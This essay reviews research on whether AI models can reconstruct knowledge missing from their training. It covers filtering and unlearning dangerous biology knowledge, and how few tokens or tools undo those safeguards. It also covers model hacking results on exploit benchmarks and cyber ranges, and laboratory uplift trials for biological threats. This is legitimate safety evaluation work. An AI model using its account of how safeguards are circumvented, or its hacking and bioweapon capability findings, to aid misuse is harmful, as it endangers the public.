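ChatGPT Pro had better data than Kepler but less accurate information about what they represented. Kepler knew that he was studying planets, that the numbers were directions in the sky, and that the Earth might be moving. The model had a false story about circuits. Panchekha concedes that hiding the spherical measurements may have made the task too hard. He also wonders whether the model's wide knowledge of mathematics hindered it by giving it many more curves to consider than Kepler had. This was one run of one model, which was probably older than those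 that mastered ARC-AGI-3, judging from the other systems he mentions. Still, the model made the recognisable mistake of improving the fit without finding the law.

Mullainathan and colleagues saw the same mistake in a model for orbital mechanics. According to Zhang, they gave it many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would find the law of gravity. It learned something about orbits, but it produced a different wrong law for each planetary system. This matters for planning because a set of approximations can predict familiar cases well and then fail in a new one, as Claude Opus 4.7's idea about teleporting did in ARC-AGI-3.

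*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests how much a model relies on recognising a discovery. A 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the known facts. Three of the five cases were historical, such as relativity against Lorentz's theory of the ether, and two were invented. The model chose correctly 87 percent of the time with the real names. When the researchers replaced every name, it scored 48 percent, about the same as guessing.

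The paper interprets the results as recall rather than judgement, but the individual cases are less clear. On relativity the model was right every time, with or without the names, so it either recognised the disguised case or judged it correctly. The invented cases had no history to recall, yet accuracy still fell from 83 percent with names to 25 percent without them. Names must therefore help in another way too, probably by indicating what kind of thing each term refers to, as in the disguised Blocksworld problems. Five cases are also too few to support a general conclusion about scientific judgement.

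A simpler way to separate recall from reasoning is to test a model on research published after its training data ends. In *InquiTree* (2026), AI agents work through research questions taken from 30 scientific papers. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers that appeared after its cutoff. Some of the drop may have other causes, since newer papers could be harder and companies don't always disclose their models' cutoffs. But the drop fits the view that part of what looks like scientific reasoning is recall.

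*Hakken* (2026) is more encouraging for general methods. It describes a model that ranks possible discoveries using only the literature up to a chosen year, and reports that many later findings were predictable. The model's accuracy declined over time at nearly the same rate whether the literature stopped in 1990, 2000 or 2010. If these results are right, much of science consists of steps that can be predicted from the existing literature, and a capable reader could take them early. Such a ranking is likely to work best for new connections between known concepts, and less well for discoveries like general relativity, which needed a new account of what gravity is.

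*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that rediscovering a known result is weak evidence of creativity, even when the data has a strict date limit, because the people who design the test already know the answer, and this can influence which problem they set and which data they include. The paper considers solving an unsolved problem much stronger evidence, provided that researchers record in advance what the system knows and what help it gets. The mathematical results of 2026 come closer to this standard than any historical model does, but in mathematics, reasoning alone can supply most of the missing knowledge.

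### Taking one subject out

Developers of safeguards have run a cleaner version of the experiment by removing one subject from otherwise modern training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents using a list of technical terms. A strict filter removed everything flagged, about 8 percent of documents in the main training data. A milder filter, for the last stage of training, passed flagged documents to a second program that recovered harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

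The filtered models scored around chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Filtering still hindered relearning of the subject after 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model whose own knowledge was limited. They trained it only until it answered half of a public set of multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would get a quarter. The questions cover harmless knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge. The results therefore show that filtering can remove a modest amount of book learning, and that a model of this size doesn't work it out again from the biology left in its training data.

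Alec Radford, one of talkie's creators, and Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford studied filtering training data in units smaller than whole documents. Filtering by document misses short passages in otherwise harmless pages, and models can learn from those passages. Radford had seen this in 2019 with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English pages but which picked up some basic French, apparently from phrases that English writers had quoted. A model that seems to have worked out missing knowledge may therefore have learned it from fragments left in its training data.

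Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens from the training data. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, partly because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted the models to know biology but not medicine.

The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. With either kind of filter, the models scored around chance on medical exam questions but were not noticeably worse in biology and other subjects. When models trained with token filtering answered health questions in their own words,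 they were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

The effect also grew with the size of the model. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a filtered model always does as well at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with the square root of its computing power:

| Computing power of the filtered model | Unfiltered model that does equally well | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
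| 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 times |

The filtered model still gets better at medicine as it grows, so general ability makes up for some of the missing knowledge. But it falls further behind a model trained on the medical literature, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. This trend is evidence against the view that larger models will reconstruct whatever their training data lacked.

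Filters depend on correct labels, and a capable model might learn a subject from a few dangerous passages that a filter missed. Gradient routing, a form of knowledge localisation that Shilov and colleagues developed further in December 2025, is meant to avoid this problem. During training, it directs what the network learns from labelled dangerous text into a separate part, which developers can later delete. Rathi and Radford explain that the method should in principle tolerate poor labels, because the model learns to recognise the subject from the labelled examples. What it learns from unlabelled passages on the subject should then also end up mostly in the part that developers delete.

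### How much reading it takes to catch up

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, published in November, added active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical documents, making up 20 percent of the training data, and used some of them in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

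| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Unlearning after training | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

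At the largest size, DETER required just over 20 times as much medical text as filtering by document. It hardly affected how well the model predicted general text. The model's predictions of biology text worsened more, presumably because biology overlaps so much with medicine, but much less than its predictions of medical text.

The document filtering column is more worrying than the comparison. A model with a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data. With DETER, it needed roughly 20 novels' worth, which a computer can still process in minutes.

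These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens that the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical papers, which depends partly on knowing their style, such as how an abstract usually begins. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions about the subject. A model can probably learn to imitate medical writing long before it has a doctor's knowledge. The questions are the better measure for judging danger, although neither study tested whether a model could carry out a plan.

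A model also needs no further training to use new information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt, for example from a search tool. This supports the claim that a general system can acquire knowledge it lacks, although the same models showed no sign of being able to work it out themselves.

It also limits what filtering can do as a safeguard. A company that runs a model on its own servers can decide what the model is allowed to search. Once it releases the model for anyone to download, users can attach whatever tools they like. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other defences. One of these, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, helped where filtering alone did not. None of the combinations they tried stopped every attack.

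Finding an answer in a passage is, however, the easiest way to acquire knowledge, because somebody has already chosen a passage that contains the answer. Learning a profession means finding hundreds of sources, deciding which to believe when they disagree, and noticing what they leave out, such as tacit knowledge of laboratory work. Talkie had example programs in its prompt and could do little more than make small changes to them. How much a model gains from information depends on how well it can reason, and most of the models in these experiments reason poorly.

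### Strong reasoning with a real gap

The historical and filtered models' training data did lack some knowledge, but none of these models had more than 13 billion parameters or the long training in reasoning that produced the results of 2026. ChatGPT Pro could reason well, but its training data had covered Kepler, even though it failed to recognise him. GPT-6 Astra reasoned well on ARC-AGI-3 without prior knowledge of the worlds it was tested on, but those worlds were very small. No experiment has yet tested a model that reasons as well as the leading ones but whose training data lacked an entire science.

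The existing results could mislead in either direction. A stronger model needs fewer examples to learn something, so it might build a usable knowledge of medicine from examples too few for a small model to learn from. It could also infer missing facts from the knowledge it still has. For example, a model that has learned about cells, chemistry and evolution could probably infer that bacteria will become resistant to a widely used antibiotic.

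However, much medical knowledge comes from the results of particular trials. Someone who knows biology can think of several reasons why a drug might harm the kidneys, but researchers had to give it to patients to learn whether it does and at what dose. A strong model with no medical training data could therefore probably work out many of the mechanisms but few of the numbers, such as the dose at which a drug becomes harmful.

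The most direct experiment would be to train a leading model twice, once with a subject and once without, and compare the two with no access to outside information. Rathi and Radford note that most leading developers already filter their data to some extent, so what's missing is the comparison, and a second training run at that scale would be extremely expensive. A cheaper option might be to train a historical model on mathematics with a proof checker, which could improve its reasoning without teaching it any modern physics.

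## Did hacking ability come from general improvement or special training?

No developer has published a comparison of a leading model trained with and without one subject, but Anthropic has come fairly close in computer security. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected companies and open-source developers. Anthropic said the ability was a by-product of general progress, which would mean a developer could build a dangerous model without trying to. An outside researcher suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hack, which would mean developers have more control over whether their models gain this ability. Anthropic has since released models that it says it deliberately avoided training on security tasks, and their results give some support to both explanations.

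### The jump in April

To break into software, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that could make a program do something its makers did not intend, and then develop an exploit, a working method of using that flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, was better at both but improved much more at developing exploits. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Both models attacked a test version of the browser that lacked some of its usual defences.

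A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure a model could cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 at most, and only once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully updated programs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws that academic researchers assembled with help from several AI companies. With two hours for each flaw, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 and Mythos Preview on 157.

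Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the gains to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and point out that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. Their explanation is plausible, because repairing and exploiting a flaw both require working out what a program actually does rather than what its author intended. Anthropic also knows details of the model's training that outsiders don't. But the post describes no experiment that separates the possible causes, and the lack of explicit training doesn't rule out incidental practice. A model that practises fixing real software will meet many security flaws, even if nobody chose the exercises for that reason.

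### The case for special training

The outside researcher argued later in April that most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on attacking and defending software. Hacking suits this kind of training very well, because checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Developers can download a huge variety of free software for a model to practise on. Anthropic already had hacking tests built for safety evaluations and isolated computers on which its models practised programming, so turning these into training exercises would have taken little extra work.

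The hypothesis also explains why Mythos Preview improved enormously in security, a good deal in programming and less in most other fields. Larger models trained on more data usually improve modestly at everything, whereas reinforcement learning can quickly raise performance on a chosen task, as it did with programming contests.

The researcher inferred all this without inside information, called the argument highly speculative and did not discuss Anthropic's denial. The ease of training a model to hack shows only that Anthropic could have done it. Carlini and colleagues' post does confirm that the checks are reliable. A standard tool for detecting memory errors separates real flaws from imagined ones so well that all 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers were real.

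Uneven gains are weaker evidence of special training than they seem, because every step of an exploit or break-in has to work. If an attack has 20 steps and a model has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each, it will complete the whole attack about 1 percent of the time. If general progress raises its reliability to 95 percent per step, it will succeed 36 percent of the time. Someone who counted only completed attacks would see a thirtyfold increase and might well look for a special cause.

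### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Something like this happened in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated network for practising cyberattacks. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, a substantial but unspectacular improvement, and became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts.

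The institute also gave the models puzzles in which they had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, and no model could solve any of those before April 2025.

These targets were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

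Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were about equal, partly because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

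Epoch AI found much less evidence of a leap in finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations, including partners in Anthropic's restricted release, did record serious vulnerabilities at a rate 262 percent above the 2025 level by May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of them. The maintainers of curl, networking software that people and AI tools had already checked very thoroughly, received five reports from Mythos Preview. One was a minor flaw and four were false alarms. The security startup AISLE says even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

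Budgets matter because this kind of work is a search. Anthropic had the model rank files by how likely they were to contain something interesting, then had agents work on different files in parallel. The ranking is a heuristic, like a chess program's choice of candidate moves. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

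### Models without security training

Anthropic's later models provide better evidence about the cause, because the company has disclosed how it handled security when training several of them. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's hacking skills. It then intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on security tasks, according to the Opus 5 announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic similarly writes that any security skill in the smaller Sonnet 5 "likely emerges from its general capabilities".

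These models kept improving anyway. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most security tests when both ran without safeguards, but still well behind Mythos Preview. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5, released in July, nearly matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding vulnerabilities in tests on open-source software, with success rates of 79.4 and 80 percent. However, Opus 5 developed full exploits for only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

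The first pair of figures is the best evidence so far for Anthropic's account. A developer trained a model without security practice, and it still finds flaws about as well as the developer's most capable hacking model. This also fits Epoch AI's view that models were already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview.

The second pair is harder to explain by general ability alone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* calls the model the new state of the art on some tests of coding and professional work, yet it was far behind in exploiting flaws. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic attributes the difference to a deliberate choice not to train Opus 5 on offensive tasks. That explanation implies that such training would have helped, as the outside researcher supposed, but it doesn't establish that either Mythos model received it. Mythos 5 may instead reason better in ways that coding tests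 miss, and small differences in reliability can greatly affect a model's success with exploits.

SecurityBrief Asia reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, to identify software vulnerabilities. This training seems to have helped little at first. The testing company Irregular found the model "materially similar" to its two predecessors. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it scored 86 percent on short network security tasks and 72 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it completed none of the longer scenarios. It lost track of what it was doing over several stages and failed to adapt when an early assumption turned out to be wrong. Those are weaknesses in planning, which more practice at spotting flaws would probably not have fixed. The case is suggestive at best, because OpenAI may have used only a little of this training, or used it on the earlier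 models too.

The most likely explanation is that general progress was enough for models to learn to find flaws and gave them most of the planning ability needed for long attacks, while practice at exploitation adds a good deal more. A developer that leaves hacking exercises out of training can therefore expect a less dangerous model than it would get with them, but probably still a more dangerous one than its previous model.

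### By December

The models kept solving the harder ranges that the institute built. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In three of ten attempts, it also finished a simulated industrial control system where the earlier version had got stuck.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest range yet, a better-protected network in which the designers planted no route to success. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI's safeguards were off,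 no security team was watching the simulated network, and a set-up mistake gave the model a head start.

Zero Energy had no planted attack route, which matters for judging general ability. In The Last Ones, someone had arranged the weaknesses in a sequence that the model had to find, a little like a player working out a designer's rules in ARC-AGI-3. In Zero Energy, the Astra models put together attacks that the institute had not prepared. But nobody was watching, so the models could explore freely, whereas each probe against a real company risks exposing the intruder.

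Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp rise in hacking ability outside the ranges. The model found a flaw in a common browser and exploited it with one major defence switched off. It also found a way to alter text messages on an up-to-date phone. OpenAI's highest risk level covers models that can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, and in August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that Astra had this ability. These results don't show whether the rise came from general improvement or special training, because OpenAI had already trained one model to find vulnerabilities and may have done the same with Astra.

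Test results give some evidence about whether the models relied on memory. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It scored 39 percent on a new version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. The gap may exist because Astra read about the older flaws during training, or because the recent ones are harder, but 39 percent is still far more than recall could achieve on recent flaws. Cheng and colleagues had similar evidence for Mythos Preview, which exploited all 12 of a set of financial programs whose flaws became public only after its training data ended. In another test, it carried out an attack plan that one of ExploitBench's creators had privately considered and dismissed as too complicated.

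The special-training hypothesis came with a forecast. If practice environments were the crucial ingredient, other groups could build their own, and freely downloadable models would probably match Mythos Preview within a year. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese model, available for download since November, matches Mythos 5, which is stronger than Mythos Preview, on three new ranges, although neither could finish the institute's hardest range. The forecast was right about the timing, but this only mildly supports the special-training hypothesis, because open models had also been catching up in other ways. In July, before this result, the institute had already estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

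### Lattices

Mathematical ability can also lead to security discoveries without any practice at breaking into computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. On the smallest version of HAWK, the estimated work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the result took a system of several cooperating agents about 60 hours, with a human researcher also involved.

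In November, Anthropic published a more general result about lattices, regular grids of points in spaces of many dimensions. Some of the encryption meant to resist future quantum computers depends on lattice problems being hard to solve. To run faster, these systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which most practical attacks ignore. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new quantum algorithms use this structure, so a very large lattice with a certain structure is easier to break than an unstructured one of similar size.

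"Very large" is the important qualification. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes, gives the number of steps as

n^O(log n)

where n measures the size of the structure. This grows more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n, but the O hides a constant that can be large. As a made-up example, let the new attack take n^(4 log₂ n) steps and the old one 2^n:

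| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^400 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^1,024 |

The standards now in use have n between 256 and 1,024. The new attack gains nothing at 256, and at 1,024 it is an enormous improvement but still hopeless in practice. The real algorithm also slows down exponentially as another property of the lattice, its rank, increases. Ryan, who works at the security company Trail of Bits, advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, while cryptographers find out whether anyone can improve the attack.

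The lattice result gives some support to the view that hacking ability came from general improvement, because keeping hacking exercises out of training would not prevent such a discovery. It is weaker evidence that ability transfers between fields. Breaking a cipher on paper is mathematics, with exact definitions and a published literature, so it is close to what a model that can prove major theorems already does.

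### Why software suits general methods

Security work is unusually well documented. Public catalogues list known flaws, anyone can read the fixes to open-source programs, and researchers publish detailed accounts of how they broke into systems. Carlini and colleagues attribute part of Mythos Preview's success to its "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", and say that its exploits combined well-known techniques in new ways. Most human experts also work this way. Security work also gives fast feedback, and the final test of success is hard to fake.

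A small incident before the lattice announcement shows how much a reliable check and some background knowledge can do together. A cryptocurrency executive who had learned the paper's title posted a cryptographic hash of it, which lets anyone confirm a correct guess but doesn't help them make one. The title was 16 words long. If each word could have been any of 10,000, there would have been 10^64 possibilities, too many for any computer to try. According to Tsai's quotation from Aaronson, somebody recovered the title with two AI models, basically by trying everything plausible. The models' background knowledge of how cryptographers title their papers made the search small enough to finish.

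Neither account of Mythos Preview describes a system without domain knowledge. In both, the model had read the security literature and learned to program. The outside researcher's account adds special practice at hacking, which Anthropic's account excludes. Even with Opus 5, Anthropic left only the exercises out of training, and nothing in its statement suggests that it removed security material from what the model read. Removing it would be much harder than filtering out medicine, because an ordinary bug report or a lesson on how programs use memory also teaches something about attacking them.

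Training could not have taught the Astra models the layout of a particular network. They had to discover that for themselves in Zero Energy, and did so within hours. This strongly supports the claim that a capable system can quickly acquire the knowledge it lacks when it already knows the field and a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds.

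## What limits general ability in biology and society?

Biology and politics are harder than hacking for a general problem-solver. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, experiments take days or weeks, and many political outcomes depend on unforeseeable events. A planner in these fields is limited mostly by a lack of information, not computation. Still, Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

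### Why weapons programmes struggled

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that biological weapons have been much harder to make than most threat assessments assume. She compares the large American and Soviet programmes with smaller secret ones in Iraq and South Africa, and with that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In her account, programmes fell short because they lacked tacit knowledge or badly organised the people who had it. Materials and published science were seldom the main obstacle.

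Tacit knowledge tends to be local because scientists develop it with particular equipment and pass it on by working side by side. In the Soviet programme, a new plant received written instructions from an established one but still needed years of adjustment and help from people who had done the work before. Secrecy makes this knowledge harder to share, because a hidden programme splits its work among groups that know little about each other and can't learn from each other's mistakes.

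Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years, yet its biological attacks caused no known casualties. The group killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo in 1995 with a chemical weapon.

This history is good evidence that money, scientific papers and qualified staff are not enough. But it covers only a handful of programmes, which differed in so many ways that it is hard to separate the effects of missing skill from those of bad management. The American and Soviet programmes eventually produced weapons, so the obstacle only delayed them. None of these programmes could give a photograph of a failed experiment to an AI system trained on most of the literature and ask what went wrong.

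### Know-how on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test is a written test meant to measure practical laboratory knowledge. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which ask about laboratory methods and why an experiment failed. Most include an image. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

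Models overtook experts on this test early. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the table below, the novice figures come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) and the other two from Anthropic's September 2026 system card. The comparison is approximate because testers use somewhat different versions of the test.

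| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with internet access | 5.1% |
| Virology experts | 22.1% |
| Novices with internet access and language models | 27.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58% |

Untrained people using a language model did about as well as specialists on a written test. Part of what virologists regard as practical know-how is evidently available in text, or a model can infer it. But a written test can't measure whether someone can keep a sample sterile, and it doesn't require them to notice unprompted that something has gone wrong.

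### Novices at the bench

The research group Active Site tested whether such help carries over to real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

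The tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find out which materials and equipment they needed. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

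| Completed all three core tasks | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Prediction by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

Almost nobody in either group succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If language models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with completion rates this low would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled all five tasks in the study and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 may have slightly reduced novices' chances of success or increased them considerably, but a fivefold benefit is very unlikely.

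Some of the detailed results favour the models. On cell culture, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the group without them, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. However, heavier users of the models did no better than lighter users, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People probably learn things from watching someone handle cells that they can't learn from a written answer.

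Cell culture also complicates the argument from tacit knowledge. It depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. The researchers expected novices to find it very hard, but more than half succeeded without a mentor or AI. Some tacit skills evidently take weeks to learn rather than years.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

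Some people took the results as proof that tacit knowledge is the real barrier, while others blamed weak models. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND published a check based on the participants' chat logs and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, concentrates on choosing the right components and method at a computer, a step of the DNA task that needs no manual skill.

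The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested clumsy laboratory work. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate in the laboratory may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 percent, instead of 21 percent. People who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so 41 percent is probably too high for the rest of the group.

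The models had often given wrong advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This weakens the trial as evidence for a lasting barrier, because some of the failures came from a lack of computation that later models have made up. How much better novices would do with a current model is still a guess, because chat logs can't show what would have gone wrong next.

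The size of the effect matters. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit. They overestimated the benefit in the first trial, so this figure is only a rough guide.

### Generalists against specialists

People with some training may gain more than novices. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert user of language models. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs with one. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working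 days without AI.

Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five teams and Mythos 5.1. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Every team in both exercises had the model, so nobody knows how far apart the two groups would have been without it. With only five or six teams per exercise, the ranking could also be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a model can supply much of the specialist knowledge that a good biologist lacks when writing a plan.

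Plans for harmful scenarios did worse. In a separate trial in June, five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model proposed complicated designs where simpler ones were more likely to work, and underestimated how failures at successive steps add up. In September, reviewers found Mythos 5.1 presenting guesses as established quantities. Users who knew enough to challenge the model usually caught its errors, but users who didn't carried them into the plan, so the model is less helpful to people who lack domain knowledge.

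Mythos 5 was much stronger on tasks where a computer could score the answer. In one test, it received a small set of measurements and had to work out which genetic sequences would perform best. Its results matched those of top specialists among 57 people who had taken the same test. The measurements had never been public, so recall can't explain the results.

Anthropic concluded that neither model could replace the scarce experts its highest biological threshold refers to, but called the June decision much less clear than earlier ones. It also could not test in a laboratory whether the designs from its June trials would work, so a high grade shows only that a plan convinces experts. Anthropic still gives only approved organisations access to the version without the strictest biology safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

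### Choosing the next experiment

OpenAI observes that most advances in biology depend on laboratory experiments. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 30 spent on reading, design and analysis and 70 on laboratory work. A system that thinks instantly would still need 70 weeks, so the project would go only 1.4 times as fast. If the system also chose its experiments so well that it needed half as many, the project would take 35 weeks. That is almost three times as fast as the original, and more of the time saved would come from choosing experiments well than from thinking faster.

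Current models are not yet good at choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents saw what the scientists had known at the time and had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it.

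The criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, and a different choice may sometimes have been just as good. The scores are also imprecise because they cover only 20 decisions. But the weakness in planning is consistent with what Anthropic's reviewers saw, and planning is the ability that is supposed to make up for missing knowledge. More practice or better training could well fix the weakness.

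Experimental results can also be difficult to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data, because failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations are normal in lab work. Tests built from the clean charts in published papers may miss these problems.

### Strategy under uncertainty

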